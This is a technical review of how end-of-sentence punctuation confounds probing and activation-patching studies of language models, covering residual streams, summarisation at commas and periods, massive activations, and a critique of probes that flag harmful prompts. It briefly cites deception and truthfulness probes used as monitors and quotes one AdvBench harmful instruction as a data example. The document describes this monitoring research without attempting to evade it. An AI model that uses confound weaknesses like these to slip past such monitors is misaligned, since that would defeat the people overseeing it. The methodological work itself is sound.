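# Punctuation and sentence-final tokens as confounds in probing and intervention studies of language models

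## Probes, interchange interventions and the token where a sentence ends

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model represents the structure of a wh-question, in which a question word stands at the front and the verb lacks its usual object. They run questions such as "What did she eat?" and statements such as "She ate the cake." through the model, take the list of numbers it computes at the last token of each sentence, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two kinds apart. Every question in their set ends in a question mark and every statement in a period, so the last token is always the punctuation mark. A probe that detected only the question mark would score just as well as one that detected the structure, so a high score does not show that the model represents that structure.

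The same doubt applies outside grammar. *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on running probes during live use of a model, notes that researchers have trained probes to detect truthfulness and deceptive behaviour. Many such probes take their input at the end of a sentence or prompt, where the token is often a period, question mark or exclamation mark.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models process text in units called tokens. Many tokens are whole words, and others are fragments. For example, GPT-3 splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). The punctuation mark that ends a sentence is normally its own token.

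Virtually all modern language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector (its embedding), and a stack of layers then revises that vector. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Every token position has one. At position $t$, after layer $\ell$, it equals

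$$h_t^{(\ell)} = e_t + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a_t^{(k)} + m_t^{(k)}\right),$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding and $a_t^{(k)}$ and $m_t^{(k)}$ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of layer $k$. The vector $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is what "representation" means here: the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. It has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

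The residual stream at each token is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of the layers so far. A question mark and a period have different embeddings, so they differ before any layer has run. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it, so this difference may still be present in later layers.

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. For each position $i$, it computes a weighted sum of vectors derived from the positions $j$ and adds the result to the stream at $i$. In a model with causal attention, the weight is zero whenever $j$ comes after $i$. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes this as a mask that makes the table of weights lower triangular. Models that generate text by predicting the next token, such as the GPT and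 Llama families, use causal attention. In "She ate the cake." the representation of "ate" depends only on "She" and "ate". Bidirectional attention has no such mask, so in a model like BERT each position draws on the tokens on both sides of it.

In a bidirectional model, an end mark such as a question mark can affect the representation of every word in the sentence. A causal model computes the representations of the words before the mark without access to it, so the mark cannot affect them.

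### What a probe can show

*Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) defines a probe as a supervised classifier that predicts a property of interest from a model's representations. To build one, researchers label a set of sentences, run the model on them, and store the vector at a chosen token and layer. They then fit the classifier on some of the vectors and measure its accuracy on the rest, without changing the language model.

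The most common probes are linear. They multiply the representation $h$ by a fixed direction $w$ and compare $w^{\top}h$ with a threshold. The mass-mean probe, an especially simple version, uses the difference between the average representations of the two classes as its direction, $\theta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. Li and Kim (2026) used it in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* to test whether 25 models separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Researchers like simple probes because a more powerful classifier might learn the property on its own, from surface patterns or by memorising its training set.

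High accuracy on new sentences means that the property can be recovered from the representation, not that the model uses that information. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) gives an example using 80 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect whose text contradicts common sense, for instance by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe at the last token of the prompt recovered the stipulated answer with an accuracy of at least 0.969 in each of eight models. The models' own answers, computed in the same run, had accuracies of 0.350 to 0.525.

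Ding and Zhang then changed the representation in one of these models along a direction that separates questions with opposite answers. Shifting the vector along this direction changed the accuracy of the model's answers by at most 2.5 percentage points, although with 80 items the experiment could not have detected a change smaller than about ten points. Deleting the direction shrank the difference between the model's next-token predictions for a question and for its reversed version by 96%. These results, which probe accuracy could not have shown, indicate that the model used the direction for something, but that shifting the vector along it was not enough to change the model's answers.

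### Interchange interventions

To find out what a representation does, researchers replace it and watch the output. The standard way is the interchange intervention, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, also call activation patching. It needs two inputs. The base is the input whose run the researchers alter, and the donor is the input that supplies the replacement (many papers say "source" for donor). The procedure runs as follows:

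1. Run the model on the donor and store the representation at a chosen layer and token.
2. Run the model on the base up to the same layer.
3. Overwrite the base's representation at the corresponding token with the stored one, leaving all other positions alone.
4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual from the altered state.
5. Compare the output with the one that the hypothesis under test predicts.

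In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) ran interchange interventions at periods. They used three models fine-tuned to answer questions about short texts with True, False or Unknown. In one example, the base text opens with "Dave is nice." and the donor text opens with "Ben is purple." They replace the representation of the base's first period with that of the donor's first period, then ask whether Ben is purple. The base never mentions Ben, so an answer of True suggests that the copied representation carried the fact.

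A single success could be luck, so researchers repeat the operation over many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{number of interventions } i \text{ with } o_i = p_i}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of interventions, $o_i$ is the model's output after the $i$-th one, and $p_i$ is the output that the hypothesis predicts for it. Chauhan and colleagues define the predicted output as the answer the model would give if it had fully adopted the donor's content. Geiger and colleagues obtain it more formally by writing the hypothesis as a small causal model, making the same swap there, and taking that model's output as the prediction.

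A model can give the right output on every input and still have imperfect IIA. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that is correct on all four combinations of two truth values. The hypothesis has two intermediate variables, each with 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 interventions. Six of these give the wrong output, so IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. The network computes its correct answers in a different way from the one hypothesised.

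A successful interchange therefore establishes more than a successful probe does, because it shows that something in the transplanted vector changed the output. It does not show what that something was, because the swap transfers the entire vector. Amini and colleagues warn that when researchers intervene on representations, it is hard, "if not impossible", to determine whether only the property of interest has changed. If the researchers in the opening example copied the final representation of "What did she eat?" into the run on "She ate the cake.", they would transplant the question mark along with any wh-structure.

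A narrower operation replaces only one component of the vector. Given a base representation $b$, a donor representation $s$ and a direction $a$ of length one, it computes

$$b + \left((s-b)^{\top}a\right)a,$$

which gives the base the donor's value along $a$ and keeps everything at right angles to $a$ as it was. An optimisation procedure finds the $a$ that best produces the predicted outputs. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, applied this method to wh-questions and related sentences in the Pythia models. After "I know who the man liked" a period can follow, whereas "I know that the man liked" still needs an object such as "him". They searched for a direction that would turn the second expectation into the first. In this design the end mark is the output that the model has to predict, and the interventions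 take place at the words before it.

### Why researchers read the last token

Most studies, though, take their vector from the end of the text, which makes sense for causal models because a token's representation cannot depend on anything to its right. The representation of "What" is the same in "What did she eat?" and "What a day!" Only the last token of a sentence can receive information from all the others, so a property that depends on the whole sentence, such as whether it is true or grammatical, is not fully available at any earlier token. The model also produces its next token from its state at the last token of the prompt, so a probe there works on the state from which the answer comes.

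Measurements mostly support this. *Monkey Jump* (2026) trained linear classifiers on the 30th, 20th and 10th token from the end and on the final token. Accuracy rose toward the end, as expected if later positions had gathered more of the text. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the last token with two ways of combining all tokens, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The last token separated the classes significantly better in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. The comparison somewhat favors the last token, because six of those eight results were against a method that scores every token along a direction fitted only at the last token and keeps the highest score. Plain averaging over tokens came much closer, and for sentiment it was slightly ahead in all three models, though not significantly.

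Convenience is at least as important a reason for using the last token. The most informative part of an ungrammatical sentence is arguably the critical region, the word or words where it first differs from its grammatical counterpart, but someone has to mark that region by hand. In BLiMP, a large collection of such sentence pairs, 40 of the 67 datasets have these annotations. Every sentence has a last token, and Li and Kim used the closing punctuation mark where the annotations were missing. The end of a sentence is also a natural place to track a model's reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses the last token of each sentence in a model's written reasoning to predict whether the model has settled on an answer.

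A sentence-final token is the last token of a sentence, usually its end mark and otherwise its last word piece. The "last token" in a study is not always an end mark. Sadeghi and Becker cut their reviews off after 120 words, so the last token of a longer review could be part of any word.

### What an end mark carries besides the property under study

A confound is a feature that varies with the property under study and could produce the same result. Amini and colleagues used probes to predict the grammatical gender of Spanish nouns from representations of whole sentences, with more than 90% accuracy. They then added a copy of each sentence that changed only the gender of the noun and the words agreeing with it, even when the result was implausible, such as a man giving birth. Accuracy fell to around 60%, not far above chance. Much of what the probes had detected was context that correlates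 with gender in ordinary text.

Researchers often fit a second probe on randomly shuffled labels and require the real probe to beat it. This guards against chance and memorisation, but not against confounds from punctuation. A probe that responded only to the question mark would pass easily, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to punctuation as well as to grammar.

At least three kinds of information at an end mark can be mistaken for the property a study is investigating. One is the identity of the mark itself, which is present in the vector from the embedding onward, even if the preceding sentence is nonsense.

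Sentence-boundary information is what the representation encodes about whether a sentence has ended and what type it is, such as statement or question. It is distinct from the token's identity, because the period in "Dr." or "3.5" does not end a sentence. Models seem to represent this difference. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists several internal features of a model that respond specifically to periods at the ends of sentences.

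The last of the three is summary information, the content of earlier words that attention has gathered at a later token. The amount that collects at end marks varies by model. In the experiments of Chauhan and colleagues, GPT-2 relied on end marks heavily and Gemma hardly at all. Summary information is the hardest of the three to deal with, because a causal model that represents wh-structure at the question mark must also have used attention to bring it there. A probe could tell questions from statements whether the vector contains that structure or only a trace of the word "what" at the start of the sentence.

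## What language models store at periods, commas and question marks

Little proof is needed that a model stores which end mark a token is, because the token's embedding already contains that information. Token identity can account for much of the variation between vectors. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) took vectors from the last word of a statement instead of its period, and statements ending in "China" sometimes formed their own cluster, whether they were true or false.

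Experiments are needed to establish that language models store sentence-boundary and summary information at punctuation marks. Most existing experiments concern periods and commas, and they usually study question marks only as part of a general class of punctuation.

### Features for the ends of sentences

The most direct evidence for sentence-boundary information comes from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite a model's vectors as combinations of a few items from a large dictionary. For a vector $h$ it computes a much longer list of numbers and then rebuilds $h$ from that list:

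$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = g(W_d z + b_d).$$

Training pushes nearly all entries of $z$ to zero for each token. Each entry is called a "feature", and researchers interpret it by collecting the passages where its value is highest.

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (March 2026) applied this method to SmolLM2, a very small model (135 million parameters). The autoencoder, trained on the model's feed-forward parts, has 36,864 features at the layer studied. The paper lists 17 of them under punctuation. The descriptions of features 13631, 4451 and 3618 mention little besides sentence-final periods. Other features respond to a wider range of boundaries: 22999 to periods and dashes, 1274 to periods, paragraph breaks and bullets, and 16562 to periods and sometimes closing parentheses or line breaks. If these descriptions are right, the vector at a final period can encode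 both that the period ends a sentence and, more generally, that a unit of text ends there. There is much less information about sentence type, since only one of the 17 descriptions mentions declarative sentences and none is specific to question marks.

GPT5-mini, a language model, wrote each of these descriptions from the 16 passages in which the feature was strongest. The descriptions are not fully reliable. The researchers put double angle brackets around the token each feature responded to, and more than a dozen of the published descriptions present the brackets themselves as the feature's meaning, for example as a web page's highlighting. GPT5-mini almost certainly mistook the brackets for part of the text. The descriptions of the punctuation features do not contain this error, but GPT5-mini wrote them using the same procedure. The paper does not test whether feature 13631 stays at zero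 for the period in "Dr.", and the description of another feature, 12378, includes digits that follow a decimal point.

### Sentiment at commas and periods

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the final period is a natural place for a summary because it can draw on the whole sentence. The idea that models do gather content there comes largely from Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They traced how GPT-2 and Pythia models process sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative. Some of the sentiment information moved directly from words like "hates" to the position where the model produces its answer, but some went first to a token with no sentiment of its own, such as a comma, and later layers collected it from there. They called this the summarization motif.

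Their main test used short stories about two people. John hates parties and avoids them, Mary loves parties and joins them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The story ends with "John feels very", and the researchers measured the logit difference between "excited" and "nervous" as the next word (a logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities). They used Pythia-2.8b, the smallest model that could do the task.

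The donor was the same story with the preferences reversed. The researchers did not copy whole residual-stream vectors. They replaced only the value vectors, whose weighted sum attention computes, and froze the weights as they were in the original run. Without the freeze, the model could have reacted to an altered comma by drawing less from it. The logit difference changed as follows:

- by -75% when they replaced the values for the whole phrase ("John hates parties,"), comma included
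- by -38% when they replaced the values for the words and left the commas alone
- by -37% when they replaced the values for the two commas alone

The commas therefore mattered about as much as all the words before them. Both stories have the same commas in the same places, so the effect comes from content the commas carried from earlier words, not from the comma's identity or its role in the sentence. The frozen weights limit this conclusion a little, because the figures describe how information flows when the model cannot adapt. An unfrozen model might partly compensate for a misleading comma.

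The researchers then put periods after the preferences and added irrelevant text, such as a sentence about John's red hat. They divided the effect of replacing the periods by the effect of replacing the phrases before them. The ratio was 0.29 with no added text, 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22, so at the longest distance replacing the periods had a slightly larger effect than replacing the phrases. Tigges and colleagues describe this as a first step, which seems right because they tested only one type of story at four short distances.

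They also tested real one-sentence movie reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They kept reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They had already found a direction in the model's vectors that tracks sentiment. Deleting the component along this direction lowered accuracy to 62% when done at every token and layer, and to 82% when done only at commas. Deleting the component along random directions had almost no effect.

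The paper's abstract reports the same results as 76% and 36%, which can look like a contradiction. The abstract counts only accuracy above chance. With two classes, guessing gives 50%, so the model had 50 points to lose. It lost 38 of them in one case and 18 in the other:

$$\frac{38}{50} = 76\%, \qquad \frac{18}{50} = 36\%.$$

Tigges and colleagues conclude that commas carry nearly half of the effect of the sentiment direction. That holds for accuracy, which fell by 38% when the direction was removed everywhere and by 18% when it was removed only at commas. The logit difference fell by 71% and 18% respectively, so by that measure commas account for about a quarter of the effect.

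In another version of the experiment, the researchers replaced each comma's entire vector with the average of all comma vectors in the dataset. This kept what commas have in common, including their identity, and removed only what varies from one review to another. Accuracy fell by 19 points, about as much as when they removed the sentiment direction at the commas.

Summaries can also form at ordinary words. The researchers gave GPT-2 small template reviews that ended with "Conclusion: This movie is". Two attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) wrote the review's sentiment to the word "movie", and later heads used it. A study that reads a noun instead of an end mark could therefore have the same problem.

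### Truth at the end of a statement

Marks and Tegmark used an interchange intervention to find where LLaMA-2 models store information about whether a statement is true. Their prompt gives two labelled examples, one about Tokyo (true) and one about Hanoi (false), and ends with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" for the model to complete with a label. The donor prompt replaces "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the last statement true.

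They copied the donor's vector into the base run for one token and one layer at a time, and after each swap they recorded

$$\log P(\text{TRUE}) - \log P(\text{FALSE}).$$

The higher this value, the more the swap moved the model toward calling the false statement true. In LLaMA-2-13B, swaps had a large effect in three groups of states. One group is at the name of the city, where the swap more or less replaces Chicago with Toronto. Another is at the end of the prompt, in vectors that already contain the answer, because the output layer converts them directly into words such as "true". The third is between these, at the last word of the statement and at its period.

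The tokens at this middle location are the same in both prompts, so the swap changes neither the punctuation mark nor the fact that a statement has ended. The vectors can differ only because attention has brought in information that depends on the city's name. Marks and Tegmark hypothesise that this information is whether the statement is true. The swap alone cannot establish that, since a vector that recorded only "Toronto" could have a similar effect.

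A second experiment gives some evidence against this. The researchers computed a mass-mean direction from true and false statements about cities, half of them negated with "not", and added it to the vectors in the middle group while the model judged statements about Spanish vocabulary. In LLaMA-2-13B, this moved the answers for false statements 85% of the way to the answers for true ones. Information about city names could hardly have this effect on statements about vocabulary. However, a direction computed from likely and unlikely text endings moved the answers 70% of the way, even though it is a poor guide to truth on many datasets. Some of the effect may therefore have little to do with truth.

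Where models store this information also depends on the model. LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B gathered the relevant information at the end mark for both city statements and Spanish translations, while LLaMA-2-70B did so for the city statements but not for the translations. Testing only the city statements would have wrongly suggested that the largest model generally summarises statements at the period.

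### Rebuilding and deleting text

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, looked at stored context more generally, without choosing a property such as sentiment or truth. They collected a token's vectors from all layers, combined them into one vector $e_i$, and trained a copy of the language model to reconstruct the preceding text from it. The score for token $i$ is

$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i),$$

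where $w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1}$ are the tokens before it. A low score means that the reconstruction worked well. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, determiners (such as "the") and punctuation had the lowest average scores, and nouns had among the highest.

This shows that much of the earlier text can be recovered at punctuation, but, like a successful probe, it does not show that the model uses that information. The trained copy can also fill in part of the text from what it has learned about ordinary English.

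Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted these tokens from the input to test whether performance depends on them. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and BABILong, in which the model has to find facts scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant text. The table gives accuracy in percent. Stop words are common function words such as "the" and "and".

| Model | MMLU, full text | MMLU, no punctuation | MMLU, no stop words | BABILong, full text | BABILong, no punctuation | BABILong, no stop words |
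|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 39.1 | 34.7 | 42.0 | 37.7 | 33.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 41.1 | 35.9 | 37.3 | 32.2 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.0 | 41.9 | 36.5 | 38.8 | 35.9 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2 | 34.8 | 33.2 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 32.6 |

Without punctuation, the models lost about one point on MMLU and three to five points on BABILong. Deleting stop words was usually worse.

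The losses are weak evidence that models keep context in such tokens, though Razzhigaev and colleagues take them as support for that view. Text without periods or commas is harder to read, sometimes ambiguous, and unlike most training text, so accuracy could fall even if punctuation stored nothing. Chauhan and colleagues avoided this problem by altering the vectors at punctuation and leaving the text intact.

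Razzhigaev and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to remove only the stop words and punctuation marks that made no difference to the meaning. On BABILong, this lowered Mistral-7B's score to 31.2% and Qwen2.5-1.5B's to 30.8%, both below their scores after all stop words and punctuation were removed (31.4% and 32.2%). This leaves the cause of the damage unsettled, because removing fewer tokens should have done less harm if the damage came mainly from losing tokens where the models store information.

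### Very large values at the first period

In some models, certain periods also hold a few enormous numbers that hardly depend on the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found them in many models and called them massive activations. An entry of a vector counts as one if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 times the median or more. In one LLaMA-2-7B example the median was 0.2 and the four largest entries were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. They always occur in the same two coordinates, at the starting token and at the first period or newline. Other models have them elsewhere:

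| Where the very large values occur | Models |
|---|---|
| Starting token only | LLaMA-2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| Starting token and first period or newline | LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat |
| Starting token, delimiters such as periods and commas, and some words such as "and" | LLaMA-2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

The pattern can also depend on whether the input includes the special token that many models use to mark the beginning of a text. *House of Cards* (2024) found that in Mistral-7B, the very large values appeared at the first period when this token was absent. When the token was present, they appeared there instead. Two studies could therefore run the same model on the same sentence and get very different vectors at the period.

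Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how a period comes to have such values. Before each attention or feed-forward part, the model rescales the vector to a standard length:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries. It also multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The embeddings of periods and newlines point in almost the same direction as the list of these constants, so the result is unusually large. Many attention heads then give most of the weight at that position to the token itself. The starting token is in the same situation, because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. With little coming in from the context, a fixed sequence of operations turns the vector toward one particular direction $s$. A feed-forward part in an early layer responds to the squared component along $s$,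 producing roughly $\lambda (s^\top \tilde{h})^2$ in a few coordinates, where $\tilde{h}$ is the rescaled vector and $\lambda$ is very large. The values then remain in the residual stream until a late layer cancels them, which means that they are present in the middle layers, where researchers often place their probes.

The model depends on these values but not on their variation. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero in LLaMA-2-7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their average left accuracy at 68.94%. The values behave like constants that the model stores at convenient tokens.

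For anyone comparing vectors they cause a good deal of trouble. Cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two vectors agree in direction, is the easiest case to work out. Suppose that two period vectors share a very large part $m$ and have otherwise different remainders $r$ and $r'$ of equal length $\rho$. Their similarity is

$$\cos = \frac{\lVert m \rVert^2 + r^\top r'}{\lVert m \rVert^2 + \rho^2}.$$

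LLaMA-2-7B has 4,096 entries per vector, so if ordinary entries have a typical size of 0.5, $\rho$ is about 32. The smaller pair of values from the example above, 802 and 477, gives $\lVert m \rVert \approx 933$. Two periods with these large values would then have a similarity of about 0.999 even if their remainders were orthogonal ($r^\top r' = 0$). A period with the large values and one without them would have a similarity near zero, even if they followed sentences with the same meaning.

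Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, has a similar weakness. If only some of the vectors have the large values, the first component will mostly separate those vectors from the rest. Even if all of them do, the large values can dominate the variance because they differ between texts. Over 100 long texts, the two largest entries in LLaMA-2-7B had standard deviations of 141 and 83, which gives a combined variance of about 26,800. About 4,000 ordinary entries with a standard deviation of 0.5 would add only about 1,000. Subtracting the mean vector removes the constant part of the large values but not this variation. The values would probably vary less across short sentences from a single template.

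The fluctuation can also affect a mass-mean probe. With 100 sentences in each class and a standard deviation of 141, chance alone would typically make the class averages for that entry differ by about $141\sqrt{2/100} \approx 20$. Differences in ordinary entries would be far smaller.

This might have happened with Marks and Tegmark's truth probes. They trained the probes on single statements without the labelled examples, so the period they read was the first in the text, where LLaMA-2-7B has its large values. Consistent with this, mass-mean probes did worse than other probes in LLaMA-2-7B and about as well in the larger models. But LLaMA-2-70B also has large values at delimiters and did not show the same weakness, which is evidence against this explanation.

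Interchange interventions can go wrong in two opposite ways. If the base has the large values at its period and the donor does not, a swap of the whole vector deletes a constant that the model relies on. The output may then change for reasons unrelated to the property under study. This could happen when one period is the first in its text and the other is not, or possibly when a question mark replaces a period. (The drop to 36.75% is an upper bound of sorts, since it also involved the starting token.)

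If both vectors have the large values, a swap may have too little effect. Rescaling divides every entry by the length of the vector. In the example above, the length is 933 instead of 32, so the ordinary entries reach the next layer at about one-thirtieth of their usual size. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that, after rescaling, the vectors of different tokens with such values are almost identical. Any content in the ordinary entries is then hard for later layers to use, so a failed swap at a first period would not show that the model stores no summaries at periods in general. Chauhan and colleagues found heavy reliance on end marks in GPT-2, which does not have this problem because it has the large values only at the starting token.

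Tokens with very large activation values attract attention whatever they mean. In LLaMA-2-7B, two tokens have such values, and they receive most of the attention from the third layer onward. A plot in which every word attends to the first period is therefore not evidence that the period holds a summary. Tigges and colleagues reduced the risk of misreading attention patterns by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector it applies to, which shows how much information moves. They confirmed the result with interventions.

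### Larger and newer models

Token identity is present in transformers of any size that start from embeddings. The evidence for separate sentence-boundary features, however, comes from a model with 135 million parameters, and researchers would need to replicate it in a larger model before generalizing.

Whether a model produces very large values depends on its design. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found them in Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They also trained 7-billion-parameter models with small design changes. In the standard design the largest value was 3,818. Adding a rescaling step after each attention and feed-forward part reduced it to 520, and a variant that rescales only part of the input to attention reduced it to 92. The changed models predicted text as well as the standard one. A newer model may therefore lack these values, which a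 researcher can check by looking at the largest entries at each token.

Findings about summary information are the hardest to extrapolate. Tigges and colleagues suggested that this information may become more important as models handle longer texts, and their results with added sentences give some support to this. But in LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model in any of these tests of summarisation, the end mark mattered for one type of statement and not for another. Model families also differ, and Gemma relied little on end marks in the experiments of Chauhan and colleagues.

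## How the final punctuation mark can mislead a probe

The end of a sentence can mislead a probe in three ways:

- The classes end in different marks, as in the opening example of wh-questions and statements.
- Researchers read one class at the end of a sentence and the other in the middle of one. The probe can then pick up whether a sentence has just ended.
- All sentences end in the same mark, but the summary stored there includes something that correlates with the property, such as how probable the sentence is or whether it contains "not".

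One dataset can have several of these problems, and the remedies differ. Ending every sentence with a period makes the final marks identical but doesn't remove differences between the summaries.

### A probe with two coordinates

A probe can depend mainly on the final punctuation mark instead of the property it is meant to detect. Suppose a representation has only two entries. The first is +1 if the sentence has the property and -1 if it does not. The second is +3 if the sentence ends in a question mark and -3 if it ends in a period, so the mark affects the vector more than the property does.

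If all positive sentences end in question marks and all negative ones in periods, every positive has the vector $(1, 3)$ and every negative has $(-1, -3)$. These are also the class means, so the direction of the mass-mean probe is

$$\theta = (1, 3) - (-1, -3) = (2, 6).$$

The probe predicts "positive" when $\theta^{\top}h$ is above zero, the midpoint between the classes. Positive sentences score $2 + 18 = 20$ and negative ones score $-20$. The probe is 100% accurate, including on new sentences of the same kind.

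On mismatched sentences, meaning positives that end in a period and negatives that end in a question mark, the scores are

$$\theta^{\top}(1, -3) = 2 - 18 = -16, \qquad \theta^{\top}(-1, 3) = -2 + 18 = 16.$$

The probe gets every one of them wrong, more because of the data than because of the type of probe. In the training sentences the two entries always agree, so nothing favors the first over the second, and a logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights finds the same direction.

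An accuracy of 0% at least makes the problem obvious. If half of the test sentences are mismatched, accuracy is 50%, and a researcher might conclude that the model does not represent the property, even though the first entry encodes it perfectly.

Real datasets usually have some exceptions. Let $p$ be the share of each class that follows the pattern. The class means are then $(1, 3(2p-1))$ and $(-1, -3(2p-1))$, and the direction is

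$$\theta = (2,\ 6(2p-1)).$$

A mismatched positive now scores $2 - 18(2p-1)$, which is above zero only if $p < 5/9$, or about 0.556.

| Share following the pattern | Direction | Score of a mismatched positive | Accuracy on new data with the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | (2, 6) | -16 | 100% |
| 90% | (2, 4.8) | -12.4 | 90% |
| 75% | (2, 3) | -7 | 75% |
| 60% | (2, 1.2) | -1.6 | 60% |
| 55% | (2, 0.6) | +0.2 | 100% |
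| 50% | (2, 0) | +2 | 100% |

Even when 40% of the sentences are exceptions, the probe does no better than guessing from the final punctuation mark alone. The jump to 100% is sudden because the example has no noise. With real vectors, the change would be gradual.

The cut-off depends on the relative size of the two effects. If the entries are $\pm a$ for the property and $\pm b$ for the mark, mismatched sentences go wrong when

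$$2p - 1 > \frac{a^2}{b^2}.$$

A mass-mean probe can separate sentences mainly by their final punctuation mark instead of by the property it is meant to detect. If the mark is twice as strong as the property, this happens when the mark matches the label in more than 62.5% of sentences. It never happens if the mark is weaker than the property, so a difference in punctuation does not necessarily ruin the probe.

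Logistic regression can make better use of mismatched sentences, because once the training data include some, only the first entry separates the classes completely. But a strong penalty on large weights pushes it back toward the mass-mean direction. And with thousands of entries and only a few mismatched sentences, it may memorise those sentences.

The choice of metric can also make the same probe look flawless or useless. Suppose the probe with direction $(2, 6)$ is tested on sentences that all end in a period. Positives score -16 and negatives -20, so the probe labels everything negative and its accuracy on the positives is 0%. But every positive still scores higher than every negative. AUROC, a common metric that depends only on this ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. Here it is 1.0, the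 highest possible value.

### Harmful prompts and their end marks

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) trained probes on 12 small models to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The harmful training prompts came from AdvBench, a set of 520 instructions such as "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb", and the harmless ones came from a cleaned version of Alpaca, a large set of everyday instructions. A classifier that saw only the final punctuation separated the two sources with an AUROC above 0.99. A probe could have done equally well on these prompts without any information about harm, so Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation from every prompt before computing representations.

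The paper states that AdvBench prompts all end in a period and that Alpaca instructions usually do not. According to its table of removed marks, 100% of the AdvBench prompts had a mark removed, compared with 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts. Public copies of the datasets show the opposite. None of the first 100 AdvBench prompts has an end mark. Of the 100 instructions on the *alpaca cleaned* page, at least 73 end in a period or question mark and 21 have no end mark.

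The size of the imbalance does not match either. If $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the shares of harmful and harmless prompts with an end mark, a classifier that checks only whether there is one has

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + |q_1 - q_0|\right).$$

The paper's figures give 0.9995, which fits its claim of more than 0.99, but shares of 0% and 78% (73 of 94) give 0.89. Swapping the two rows of the table would therefore correct the direction but not the number. Unless Llorente-Saguer worked with altered copies, the confound is real, but it is weaker than reported and in the opposite direction.

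A probe can associate either the presence or the absence of an end mark with harm, and which one it learns affects how it performs on new data. Llorente-Saguer also used two other harmful datasets, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and the paper's table lists no end marks for either. If AdvBench prompts ended in periods, a probe that had learned "period means harmful" would fail on these datasets, revealing the confound. If AdvBench prompts have no end mark, a probe that had learned "no end mark means harmful" would succeed on both and seem to generalise. Success on several harmful datasets is therefore weak evidence against a punctuation confound when their prompts all end the same way.

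The probes worked without the end marks. When Llorente-Saguer read the last token of the stripped prompts in four instruction-tuned models, AUROC ranged from 0.958 to 0.979, with a mean of 0.972. The paper has no results for probes on the original prompts, so how much the marks would have added is unknown. Despite the high mean AUROC, the probes caught only 69% of harmful prompts at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

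Stripping the final punctuation mark also makes the last token a word, and in AdvBench that word is sometimes "bomb" or "theft". A probe at this position can use the word's identity much as it could have used the mark's. The word is at least related to harm, but a probe that recognises "bomb" has not necessarily detected a harmful request.

Other common controls do not equalise final punctuation. *Skin-Deep* (2026) compared 500 harmful requests, 200 of them from AdvBench, with 500 harmless instructions, half of them from Alpaca. It matched the two groups by number of tokens and, in one analysis, read the final token of the raw prompt. Matching length does not match punctuation, so unless researchers also equalise the end marks, the final token in such a comparison will often be a word in the harmful group and a period in the harmless one.

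### Reading positions that differ

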